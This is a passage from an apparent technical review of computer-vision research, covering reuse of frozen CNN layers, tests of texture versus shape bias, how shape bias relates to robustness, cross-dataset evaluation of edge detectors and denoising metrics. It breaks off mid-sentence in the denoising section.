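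High accuracy with a copied, frozen first layer doesn't necessarily show that its features are useful on the new dataset. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) reports that in deeper versions of VGG trained on CIFAR-10, leaving the first layer untrained and frozen made almost no difference to accuracy. If the later layers can compensate for an untrained first layer, they can also compensate for a copied one whose features suit the new dataset poorly.

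### What a passed reuse test permits

If the transfer network matches the baseline, an engineer can keep the copied layers and train the rest on labelled images from the new setting. This result applies only to the layers and network design tested, with about as many training images as in the test. If the transfer network and the control fall equally short of the baseline, the features may still be good, and fine-tuning is the next thing to try. Retraining early layers after conditions shift is a separate decision.

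Passing the test does not show how well the network would work on B if deployed unchanged. As in the example of the sideways camera, the later layers adjust to B before anyone measures accuracy there, and a network with fixed weights cannot adjust.

Rahman and Bagci tested the two kinds of transfer separately. Their score of 0.979 came from networks trained on X-rays from both dental clinics, but not on the patients in the test. To test how well a network works unchanged at a new clinic, they trained on one clinic's X-rays and tested on the other's. The score fell by only 0.005 in one direction and 0.011 in the other. But in the second direction, the share of caries cases the network found fell from 94% to 88%, with a margin of error of almost 15 points. Both clinics used the same X-ray hardware, so even this test does not show how the network would perform with a different sensor.

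## Measuring reliance on texture, shape and colour

A reuse test shows that new later layers can work with a set of early features, but it does not show which of those features determine a finished network's answers. A network could recognise a cow by the outline of its body, the pattern of its hide or the green of the pasture. If all three identify cows equally well in the training photographs, high accuracy on similar photographs will not show which one the network uses.

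Which cue a network relies on matters when conditions change, because few changes affect texture, shape and colour equally. Snow covers the texture of a road but leaves the outlines of the cars on it. A new stain changes the colour of a tissue sample more than the shapes of its cells. A network that relies on texture may fail when surfaces look different, even if its edge filters still work.

### Two test designs

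A cue-conflict test makes shape and texture disagree:

1. Collect pictures of objects and pictures of textures from the same set of classes, and keep those that the networks classify correctly.
2. Combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, for example a cat's outline with an elephant's skin.
3. Run each hybrid through the network and record whether the answer matches the shape, the texture or neither.
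4. Leave out the answers that match neither, and compute

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of such images and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7/60.1 = 19.5%. The remaining 40% of the images, in which it named neither, did not affect the score.

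A cue-suppression test damages one cue at a time:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on ordinary images.
2. Alter the images so that one cue suffers and the others mostly survive. Cutting an image into squares and shuffling them damages shape, smoothing damages texture, and conversion to grey removes colour.
3. Measure accuracy again and divide it by the original accuracy.

When datasets have different numbers of classes, it makes sense to subtract the accuracy of random guessing first:

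relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With ten classes, a fall from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5.

Cue conflict measures which cue a network prefers when cues disagree, while cue suppression measures how much the network depends on each cue, so the two designs can give opposite impressions of the same network. Suppose a network gives a class three points if its texture is present and two points if its shape is present, then picks the class with the most points. Texture wins every conflict by three to two, so the shape bias is 0. But the network can still classify images without texture, because the correct class wins by two to nothing when smoothing removes the texture. If shuffling removes the shape instead, the correct class wins by three to nothing. A network that gives points only for texture would also have a shape bias of 0, but smoothing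 would reduce it to guessing.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) introduced the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness*. They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, spread over 16 classes such as bear, bottle and truck. For man-made objects, the texture picture often showed many of them together, such as bottles side by side. They then made 1,280 hybrids by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture while matching the Gram matrices of another. They excluded the 80 hybrids whose shape and texture belonged to the same class.

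Ten people saw each hybrid for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Of their answers that matched either cue, 95.9% matched the shape. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, mostly chose the texture:

| | shape bias |
|---|---|
| people | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Two further groups of ten people were told to ignore either the texture or the shape. Those ignoring the texture answered almost exactly as before, and those told to ignore the shape still showed a substantial shape bias. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of the texture pictures instead of using style transfer, so that the texture stayed inside the object. The networks preferred texture less strongly with these images, although the researchers found the images harder to interpret.

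The score also depends on how a network was trained. AlexNet reached 42.9% here but 28.2% in the tests by Hermann and colleagues, who used a copy trained on random crops of the photographs. A difference of a few points between two designs is therefore weak evidence that the designs themselves caused it.

A network might favour texture because ImageNet requires little else. A modified ResNet-50 whose units each take input from at most 9 × 9 pixels cannot detect how the parts of a whole animal are arranged. It still placed the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of test images, compared with 92.9% for the normal network.

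Geirhos and colleagues then removed this shortcut by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This roughly preserved the object's outline but made its surface useless for identifying its class. Trained on these images, the 9 × 9 network reached only 10.0% accuracy on the repainted test set, while the normal ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. It also reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training on them, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted ones. The same architecture can therefore learn either preference, depending on its training images.

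### Crops, augmentation and the training objective

Painted photographs are an extreme intervention, and Hermann and colleagues looked for milder causes. They first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture, using large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less time to learn the large letter.

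One cause of texture bias is random cropping, a routine step in training. The crops can cover as little as 8% of a photograph, so a crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Training on the centre of each picture instead raised the shape bias of all four networks tested by about 5 to 9 points, but lowered their ImageNet accuracy by 3 to 9 points.

Altering the appearance of the training images (augmentation) had a larger effect. The table shows a ResNet-50 with each change added to those above it:

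| training | shape bias | accuracy on ImageNet | accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + alterations on 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

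The network learned to use shape better. Its share of correct shape answers rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, so worse texture recognition alone does not explain the improved ratio.

The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But when Hermann and colleagues trained with labels and applied SimCLR's alterations, the shape bias was 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage. Replacing all of ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, the operation that vision transformers use, made little difference (20.2% instead of 23.2%).

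They also tested whether texture-biased networks contain information about shape. They froze two networks trained on ImageNet and trained linear classifiers on their internal responses to the hybrids. Classifiers trained on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would give 6.25%. Accuracy for shape fell in the final layers of both networks, which suggests that these layers discarded some of the considerable shape information the convolutional layers had computed.

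This is encouraging for reuse, because an engineer who keeps the convolutional layers also keeps that information. It does not help when the network is deployed unchanged, because the old final layers still make the decision.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that style transfer spreads the texture in cue-conflict images over the background as well as the object. The texture class therefore covers far more of the picture. The transferred "texture" also includes colour and pieces of contour. The researchers add that the human participants chose between silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

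Their own test used 800 photographs from 16 classes, mainly those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of a given photograph. They answered by clicking on words instead of icons. To disrupt global shape, the researchers cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. For local shape they used a 6 × 6 grid. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but tries to preserve strong edges, reduced texture. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

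| | global shape disrupted | local shape disrupted | texture reduced | colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

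The images were 224 pixels wide, so the squares were about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one. The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when the 75-pixel squares were rearranged, but lost most of it when the squares were 37 pixels wide. Its accuracy seems to depend much more on object parts being intact than on their being in the right places.

Modern training more than doubled the figure for local shape without changing the architecture. This training lasted 600 passes through the data and included mixed and partly erased images. But not every recent network benefits. MobileNetV3, a CNN designed for phones and other small devices, was the most vulnerable of the 12 networks to all four changes.

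The contrast between 28% and 80% is hard to interpret because the two changes are not equally severe. In a check on 800 images, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail, by two measures of texture, so a network that depended heavily on texture could have used what remained. Shuffling leaves texture intact inside each square but moves every contour, and there is no common scale for comparing the two kinds of damage. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on average with texture reduced and 24% with local shape disrupted. Texture therefore mattered more there than in the 16-class test, although the network still depended more on local shape for 88% of the classes. The exceptions included zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls.

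Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the image. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the grid lines from shuffled images onto unshuffled ones. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, while full shuffling reduced it to 7%. False edges could account for about half of that loss, although the lines also interrupt some real contours. The better-trained ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy from the lines (falling to 55%) but kept 34% after shuffling, so its advantage on shuffled images does not come from tolerating false edges.

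The scoring rule somewhat disadvantaged the networks compared with the people. A network got credit only if it gave the correct class a probability above 0.5, whereas a person chose one word or clicked "not clear". When the network's most probable class counted as its answer instead, the standard ResNet-50's score with local shape disrupted rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXt V2's rose from 65% to 75%, which is close to the human figure.

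Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the images reduce a cue without fully removing it, and may add artefacts. They also note that training that erases or mixes parts of images resembles some of the tests, which could favour modern networks. Their human participants saw each picture very briefly and had few classes to choose from. They leave open how much of the difference between networks comes from architecture and how much from training.

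### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression tests with ResNet-50s trained from scratch on five medical and five satellite datasets. Removing colour caused large losses on most of the medical sets, but not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Reducing texture moderately affected results on images of tissue and blood cells, but had little effect on photographs of the retina or skin. The satellite networks depended strongly on texture, and lost less performance than networks for ordinary photographs when shuffling disrupted local shape. This makes sense, because rearranging the parts of a field or a housing estate doesn't change what it is.

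The retina network classified only 57.5% of its images correctly to begin with, so the share of accuracy it retained is weak evidence of what a useful retinal classifier would need. Starting from ImageNet weights left most of the patterns in place, but it reduced the satellite networks' accuracy losses from missing texture or colour by up to 20% and made the blood-cell network more sensitive to shuffling.

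A hospital that plans to change its stain or its camera's colour settings therefore cannot infer much from a network's shape bias on images of cats and elephants. Suppression is more practical here because it works on the hospital's own images, whereas style transfer would need classes with distinct shapes as well as distinct textures.

### Faults in both designs

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked whether people can recognise both cues in the original hybrids. Twenty-two participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time, and they often disagreed about the texture. If one cue is hard to recognise, a choice between the two does not measure preference alone.

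Because shape bias is a ratio, it also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A rise in shape bias may also mean only that texture recognition has fallen sharply.

The test also ignores most of a network's possible answers. If its first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list turns a wrong answer into a correct shape answer. Restricting the list changed the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 by only a few points. For a ResNet-50 trained to withstand strong adversarial changes (small alterations designed to mislead it), the shape bias was 90% with all the labels and 74% with the restricted list.

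As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 images in which shape and texture never appear together. The shape images are white contours on black, from classes such as clocks and hourglasses. The texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside an object, from classes such as strawberries and cheetahs. Each cue receives its own sensitivity score:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

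where rᵢ is the rank of the correct label in the network's full list of answers for image i. If the correct label comes first, second and fourth in three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, which is almost no preference. The adversarially trained network scored lower on both, with 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture, despite its shape bias of 74% or more. A high shape-bias ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network is better at recognising shape.

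The new test has weaknesses too. Its shape and texture images come from different classes, so it compares, for example, how well a network recognises hourglasses with how well it recognises strawberries. It also never puts shape and texture in conflict, so it cannot show which one a network would follow. Kim and colleagues judged the test partly by whether it confirmed their expectation that certain training methods increase reliance on shape. When they used classes with less distinctive shapes and textures, the expected differences disappeared.

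They applied the same criterion to the suppression test and found that it did not show the expected move towards shape, even for networks trained on stylised images, though they compared only three such networks. They also object that the suppression design still depends on a ratio. This objection applies less to the published results, which list every cue separately, but dividing by the original accuracy can still make a poor network look robust.

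### Is texture bias built into convolution?

Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that texture bias is a property of feedforward CNNs that no amount of data or augmentation will remove. Their small receptive fields favour local statistics, and pooling discards the exact positions that define a global shape. Kayyam concludes that better shape recognition requires new architectures, such as those with feedback connections or an explicit representation of how parts form a whole.

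The supporting experiment used images of 28 × 28 pixels. In training, every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so either shape or texture alone was enough to solve the task. Four kinds of network were trained on 5,000 of these images without augmentation, ten times for each condition. The test images paired the shapes and textures as in training, swapped them, or showed only one of the two cues. All the networks did almost perfectly on the familiar pairs. When the textures were swapped, accuracy collapsed because the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict and suppression tests both indicated reliance on texture.

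Small synthetic images make the cues easy to control, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion about convolution. A plain network without convolutions also did better with texture alone. The preference for texture in these images may therefore come largely from the task, since a few pixels of stripes are enough to identify the class. One of the four networks, a CNN in which only a few units could respond at a time, relied more on shape, but this gain disappeared on textured versions of handwritten digits and clothing.

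Kayyam responds to the objection that the best cue depends on the task by agreeing that texture can help on familiar images, but argues that the aim should be a balanced use of cues. Others describe texture bias as mere shortcut learning. Kayyam agrees that networks use the features that are easiest to extract, but regards this as the normal result of their architecture and training. Kayyam also separates the question of whether CNNs have an inherent bias from the question of which cue is more informative in natural photographs.

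A ResNet-50's shape bias can rise from about 20% to 62% with augmentation, and to 81% with painted images, with no change in architecture. This is the hardest evidence for Kayyam to explain. The reply is that such training changes the network's behaviour but not the mechanism, so the texture bias returns when conditions shift. One result partly fits this. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on painted images and ordinary photographs together, then fine-tuned it on ordinary photographs, and Kim and colleagues later measured its shape bias at only 23%. But in that case new training brought the texture bias back, which is different from the bias returning in a fixed network under new conditions.

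Architecture limits what training can achieve. Among the CNNs that Kim and colleagues compared, those with larger receptive fields were more sensitive to shape (a correlation of 0.94). The network restricted to 9 × 9 pixels scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. For networks with large receptive fields, the evidence suggests that training is the main influence on which cue they rely on most.

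### Which claims actually conflict

The papers' titles contradict each other more than their results do. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics stay the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts as one even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count each bottle's contours as local shape. A network that recognises small, distinctive pieces wherever they appear in an image would therefore classify by texture in Geirhos and colleagues' test and depend on local shape in Burgert and colleagues' test.

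| question | type of test | result for ordinary ImageNet CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Which cue wins when texture and global shape disagree? | cue conflict | usually texture |
| Does accuracy depend on medium-sized parts staying whole? | shuffling small squares | yes, heavily |
| Does accuracy depend on the arrangement of the whole object? | shuffling large squares | only slightly |
| Do the convolutional layers contain information about shape? | training a classifier on frozen layers | yes |

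Kayyam's published abstract, *Position*, supports this reading. It attributes most evidence of shape bias to local fragments that researchers have mistaken for global shape, which is close to what Burgert and colleagues found. The term "shape" is also ambiguous. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that many tests have focused on outer contours, although inner contours, shading and shadows also carry information about shape.

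Researchers disagree mainly over whether training can overcome the preference for texture in a purely feedforward CNN. Results for single cues also conflict. Texture alone worked better than shape alone in Kayyam's images, but Burgert and colleagues found the reverse in ordinary photographs after suppressing two cues at once. Kayyam's networks were trained on a task that a small patch of texture could solve, and Burgert's were trained on ImageNet, so both results may be correct for their own images.

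### Does shape bias predict robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues proposed that shape-based networks should be more robust, because noise, rain and snow distort textures more than outlines. Their network trained on painted images did withstand almost all of one set of distortions better than the ordinary network, with blur as the exception. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of 15 simulated corruptions, the pattern was different. In the table, a lower error is better, and the last two values for shape bias come from Kim and colleagues:

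| training images for ResNet-50 | shape bias | corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary photographs | 22% | 76.7 |
| painted photographs | 81% | 77.3 |
| both | 37% | 69.3 |
| both, then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs | 23% | 73.8 |

The network with the highest shape bias was the least robust of the four. It handled noise better than the ordinary network but handled changes in brightness much worse. The fine-tuned network had almost the same shape bias as the ordinary one but was more robust.

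Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the possible causes. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes with different kinds of additional images. All the networks classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly. The shape bias in the table follows from the counts, which cover 100 hybrids:

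| additional training images | shape answers | texture answers | shape bias | accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| painted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| edge maps, then painted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| painted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| painted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

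Training on edge maps, which contain contours but no texture, quadrupled the number of shape answers but did not make the network more robust overall. The most robust network had the lowest shape bias of those trained with additional images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that painted images help because they widely vary the appearance of natural photographs, and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. They measured shape bias by the number of shape answers, which ranks edge maps above painted photographs, whereas the ratio ranks edge maps below. Neither measure ranks the networks in order of robustness.

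The network trained on edge maps also had first-layer filters that looked much more like Gabor filters than those of the other networks the researchers plotted. But it had the lowest accuracy of the six on corrupted images, so cleaner-looking edge filters are no evidence that a network will be accurate on images with noise or frost.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper extended the question to other biases and more kinds of generalisation. They measured shape bias with the cue-conflict images, how well networks classify pictures reduced to certain levels of detail, and which levels are most vulnerable to noise. They found that none of these biases explains generalisation by itself and that most correlations reported in earlier work have many outliers. A bias towards fine detail did correlate with better generalisation, which is surprising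 if one expects coarse outlines to be more reliable.

Shape bias better predicts accuracy on new images when those images have no texture, but only up to a point. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.9% as shape bias rose from 19.5% to 48.7%. When shape bias rose further to 62.2%, accuracy on sketches stayed the same and accuracy on ordinary photographs continued to fall.

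Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, likewise found that shape is not always the better cue for telling classes apart. They added a final stage that weights shape and texture features separately for each image, instead of training the network to favour shape throughout. They report that this improved robustness to corruptions, changes of style and changes of dataset. A network that can use either cue has an advantage when nobody knows in advance which one the new conditions will damage.

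## Testing networks built for edge detection and denoising on datasets they were not trained on

In a classifier, later layers can compensate for a weak edge response, so it is seldom clear from a wrong label which feature failed. An edge detector outputs the probability of an edge at every pixel, and a denoiser outputs a cleaned image. Because these outputs are themselves low-level results, running the networks unchanged on new images tests low-level features more directly, as long as the reference answers mean the same thing in the training and new datasets.

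### Training an edge detector

*Holistically-Nested Edge Detection* (Xie and Tu, 2015) introduced HED, a design that many later detectors follow. HED starts from VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and drops its final layers. A small classifier at the end of each of the five remaining stages produces an edge map, and a last layer combines the five maps using learned weights. Xie and Tu then fine-tuned the network on BSDS500, a Berkeley dataset of 500 photographs on which several people had drawn contours by hand.

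About 90% of the pixels are not edges, so a network could be right 90% of the time by marking nothing. HED's loss for each map corrects for this:

L = −β Σ₍edge₎ log pⱼ − (1 − β) Σ₍non-edge₎ log(1 − pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the predicted probability of an edge at pixel j, and β is the share of non-edge pixels. With β = 0.9, each edge pixel counts nine times as much as each non-edge pixel, so the two groups have equal total weight.

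The people who drew the contours often disagreed. Xie and Tu treated a pixel as an edge if at least three people had marked it, and as a non-edge otherwise. *Msmsfnet* (2024) uses another common rule, which ignores pixels that only one or two people marked. If two people out of five trace a zebra's stripes, the first rule trains the network to suppress the stripes, however sharp they are, while the second provides no training signal for those pixels.

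### Scoring an edge map

To score a detector, researchers thin its output to narrow lines, apply a threshold and match the remaining pixels with the labelled edge pixels. Matched pixels can usually be up to 0.0075 of the image's diagonal apart, which is 4.3 pixels for a BSDS500 photograph of 481 × 321 pixels and about 11 for an image of 1280 × 720. *A Comprehensive Study for Edge Detection* (2024) reports that scores drop under stricter matching, so a good score does not show that a detector places edges precisely enough for measurement.

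Precision P is the share of detected pixels that match a label, and recall R is the share of labelled pixels that the detector finds. The F-measure combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose two photographs have 100 labelled edge pixels each. Photograph A has faint edges, and photograph B has strong edges and a lot of grass. The table gives the numbers of detected and matched pixels, followed by F:

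| | low threshold | high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 detected, 80 matched, F = 0.80 | 40 detected, 40 matched, F = 0.57 |
| B | 300 detected, 90 matched, F = 0.45 | 100 detected, 80 matched, F = 0.80 |
| both | 400 detected, 170 matched, F = 0.57 | 140 detected, 120 matched, F = 0.71 |

At the high threshold, precision over both photographs is 120/140 = 0.86 and recall is 120/200 = 0.60, which gives an F-score of 0.71. This is the best F-score from a single threshold, known as the ODS ("optimal dataset scale") score. Choosing the better threshold for each photograph would give 0.80, the OIS ("optimal image scale") score.

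Both scores use the test labels to choose the threshold, which is impossible in real use. If an engineer had set the high threshold on photographs like B, and a new camera produced only photographs like A, the detector would score 0.57, although its ODS on the new photographs would be 0.80. Published cross-dataset scores therefore use fixed weights but a threshold chosen with the new dataset's labels. To measure how a detector performs when deployed unchanged, a test should fix both the weights and the threshold on the old data.

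### How far local edges go

HED's separate outputs indicate how much of the task the early layers can do alone:

| output | receptive field, in pixels | ODS on BSDS500 |
|---|---|---|
| stage 1 | 5 × 5 | 0.595 |
| stage 2 | 14 × 14 | 0.697 |
| stage 3 | 40 × 40 | 0.738 |
| stage 4 | 92 × 92 | 0.740 |
| stage 5 | 196 × 196 | 0.606 |
| learned combination | – | 0.782 |

The first stage does about as well as the Canny detector, which scores 0.600. Edges drawn by different people agree with one another at about 0.80. Canny's method, published in 1986, involves no training. It smooths the image, finds where brightness changes fastest and keeps weak edges only where they connect to strong ones. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels is too small to distinguish a zebra's outline from one of its stripes, while the fifth stage covers most of the animal but locates its edges only coarsely.

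An edge map from the early layers can score closer to the full network's output when the labels include all visible edges. *Dense Extreme Inception Network* (Soria, Riba and Sappa, 2020) introduced BIPED, 250 outdoor photographs in which experts marked edges in general, not only object outlines. The paper's CNN, DexiNed, produces six edge maps. On BIPED, the first map scored 0.741 and the average of all six scored 0.859, a gap of 12 points, compared with 19 for HED on BSDS500. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

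### Scores on unfamiliar datasets

The table compares detectors on three test sets. NYUDv2 contains indoor scenes, and its edge labels come from maps that divide each scene into objects and surfaces, according to *EDMB* (2025). UDED contains 30 images, which Soria, Rouhani and colleagues selected mostly from existing datasets and labelled for edges in *Tiny and Efficient Model for the Edge Detection Generalization* (2023).

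| test set | detector | training data | ODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSDS500 | Canny | none | 0.600 |
| BSDS500 | DexiNed | BIPED | 0.729 |
| BSDS500 | SAM | object masks | 0.768 |
| BSDS500 | HED, retrained version | BSDS500 | 0.788 |
| NYUDv2 | DexiNed | BIPED | 0.658 |
| NYUDv2 | SAM | object masks | 0.699 |
| NYUDv2 | HED | NYUDv2 | 0.720 |
| NYUDv2 | EdgeSAM | NYUDv2 | 0.783 |
| NYUDv2 | SAUGE-L | BSDS500 and PASCAL VOC | 0.794 |
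| UDED | Canny | none | 0.742 |
| UDED | DexiNed | BIPED | 0.815 |
| UDED | TEED | BIPED | 0.828 |

Soria and colleagues' network, DexiNed, scored about 6 points lower on both BSDS500 and NYUDv2 than HED, which had been trained on the same kind of images and labels as the test. The DexiNed scores come from an online index of benchmark results.

Switching to a different dataset does not always lower scores this much. *Fast Edge Detection Using Structured Forests* (2014) tested a detector made of decision trees. Training it on BSDS500 instead of NYUDv2 lowered its scores on NYUDv2 by only about one point, and the reverse swap gave similar results. The photographs in the two datasets look quite different, but both sets of labels mainly mark the boundaries of objects and surfaces. DexiNed was trained on labels with a different meaning, which may explain part of its larger gap, though the two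 experiments also used very different detectors.

TEED, the CNN that Soria, Rouhani and colleagues proposed, has 58,000 parameters, compared with DexiNed's 35 million. TEED still scored slightly higher on UDED, so good edge detection on varied images does not require a large network. But UDED has only 30 images, and a few come from BIPED, the training set.

Recent detectors often start from much larger models. *Segment Anything* (2023) introduced SAM, a transformer trained on 11 million images to outline objects, and tested it on edge detection without further training. The researchers prompted SAM with a grid of 256 points, collected three object masks for each point and ran a Sobel filter over the masks. The resulting edges scored 17 points higher than Canny's on BSDS500.

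*SAUGE* (2024) adds a small trained network to SAM. Its larger version, trained on BSDS500 and PASCAL VOC photographs, achieved an ODS of 0.794 on NYUDv2 without further training, higher than detectors trained on that dataset. It scored 0.849 on BSDS500, but the difference does not measure transfer loss, because HED also scored lower on NYUDv2, even after training on it, and researchers use a looser matching tolerance there. Measuring the loss would require training the same SAUGE network on NYUDv2. The result does show that a detector can work well on unfamiliar scenes when it starts from a broadly trained model and the training and test labels have similar meanings.

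Edge detectors can also be built on image generators. *Generative Edge Detection with Stable Diffusion* (2024) reports a score of 0.870 on BSDS500, well above the 0.80 agreement between people. A network can match the annotators' consensus more closely than one annotator matches another, so the higher score is not evidence that the network detects edges better than people do. The score also comes from training and testing on the same dataset. In *gen2seg* (2025), a model built on Stable Diffusion drew much finer boundaries than SAM, even around kinds of objects that had no masks in its training data. But the reported score covers only recall below 20%, so it mostly measures the quality of the most confident edges.

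### Missed edges or different labels

A detector may score lower on a new dataset because it misses changes in brightness or colour, or because the two groups of annotators had different ideas of an edge. Soria, Sappa and colleagues (2021), in *Dense Extreme Inception Network for Edge Detection*, distinguish edges, which include all meaningful changes in intensity, from boundaries, which separate one object from another. They show that requiring just two annotators to agree removes every stripe from the annotation of a zebra image in BSDS500. Their network, DexiNed, missed such details after training on BSDS500 but found them after training on a revised BIPED, although BIPED mainly shows city scenes.

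Other datasets define edges even more narrowly. *EasyControlEdge* (2026), which adapts an image-generating model to edge detection, includes a set of floor plans in which only walls count as edges, so marking even a clearly drawn bathtub is a false positive.

A zebra with 100 outline pixels and 300 stripe pixels illustrates the problem:

| detector | labels | precision | recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
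| finds every edge | outline only | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| finds the outline only | every edge | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| finds a random quarter of all edges | every edge | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The first two detectors do exactly what their training labels asked. The third is faulty, but its precision and recall are the same as the second's. Telling them apart takes more than the scores:

1. Report precision and recall separately. High recall with low precision suggests that the detector finds more kinds of edge than the annotators marked, although noise can have the same effect.
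2. Sort the missed pixels by type and contrast. If the detector misses stripes but finds equally faint outlines, it is probably following its training labels. If it also misses outlines as strong as those it found in the old images, it has a real fault.
3. Relabel a sample of the new images by the old dataset's rules and score the detector again. Most of the loss that remains comes from the images or the detector.
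4. Photograph a test chart with steps of known contrast using the new camera. Nobody can disagree about where those edges are.

On BSDS500, SAM found 92.8% of the labelled edges at 50% precision and HED found 92.3%, although HED had the higher ODS. SAM also marked sensible edges that the annotators had left out, and *Segment Anything* attributes SAM's lower ODS to not having learned "the biases of BSDS500". *Zero-Shot Edge Detection with SCESAME* (2023) deliberately removes such edges, including details like shadows, by discarding SAM's small masks and then merging others.

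Canny is a useful control because it is not trained on labels. It scored 0.600 on BSDS500 and 0.742 on UDED, a difference that can only come from the images and labels. The learned detectors led it by 6 to 9 points on UDED, whereas the retrained HED led it by 19 on BSDS500. Much of a learned detector's advantage on BSDS500 therefore probably comes from having learned which edges to leave out. If Canny finds labelled edges in new images that a network misses, the pixels contain the information and the network has failed to use it. This check takes little computation, since Canny processed 392 images per second on a laptop where TEED processed fewer than three.

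A cleaner experiment would keep the images the same and change only the labels. The Multicue dataset allows this, since each of its 100 scenes has separate annotations for edges and boundaries. Training a detector on one type of annotation and scoring it against the other would measure how much accuracy drops because of the change in definition alone.

The choice of labels also affects which tasks an edge map is good for. Soria, Rouhani and colleagues used edge maps to find the photograph that matched a hand-drawn sketch. When the edge maps came from a large detector called BDCN, the correct photograph came first for 39.1% of shoe sketches after training on BSDS500 and 51.3% after training on BIPED. For chairs, the figures were 63.9% and 81.4%. The training photographs differed as well as the labels, but the result is a reason not to choose a detector by its BSDS500 score when the task depends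 on inner details.

### Gaussian noise and real photographs

Denoising avoids most of this ambiguity because the reference is a measurement and not a drawing. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e)

where e is the root-mean-square error in grey levels. An error of 10 levels gives 28.1 dB and an error of 2.74 gives 39.4 dB.

For years, researchers trained and tested denoisers by adding Gaussian noise to clean photographs, with the same strength σ at every pixel and no relation between neighbours. Noise on a camera's sensor depends on brightness, because light arrives as a random stream of photons. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, approximate its variance as

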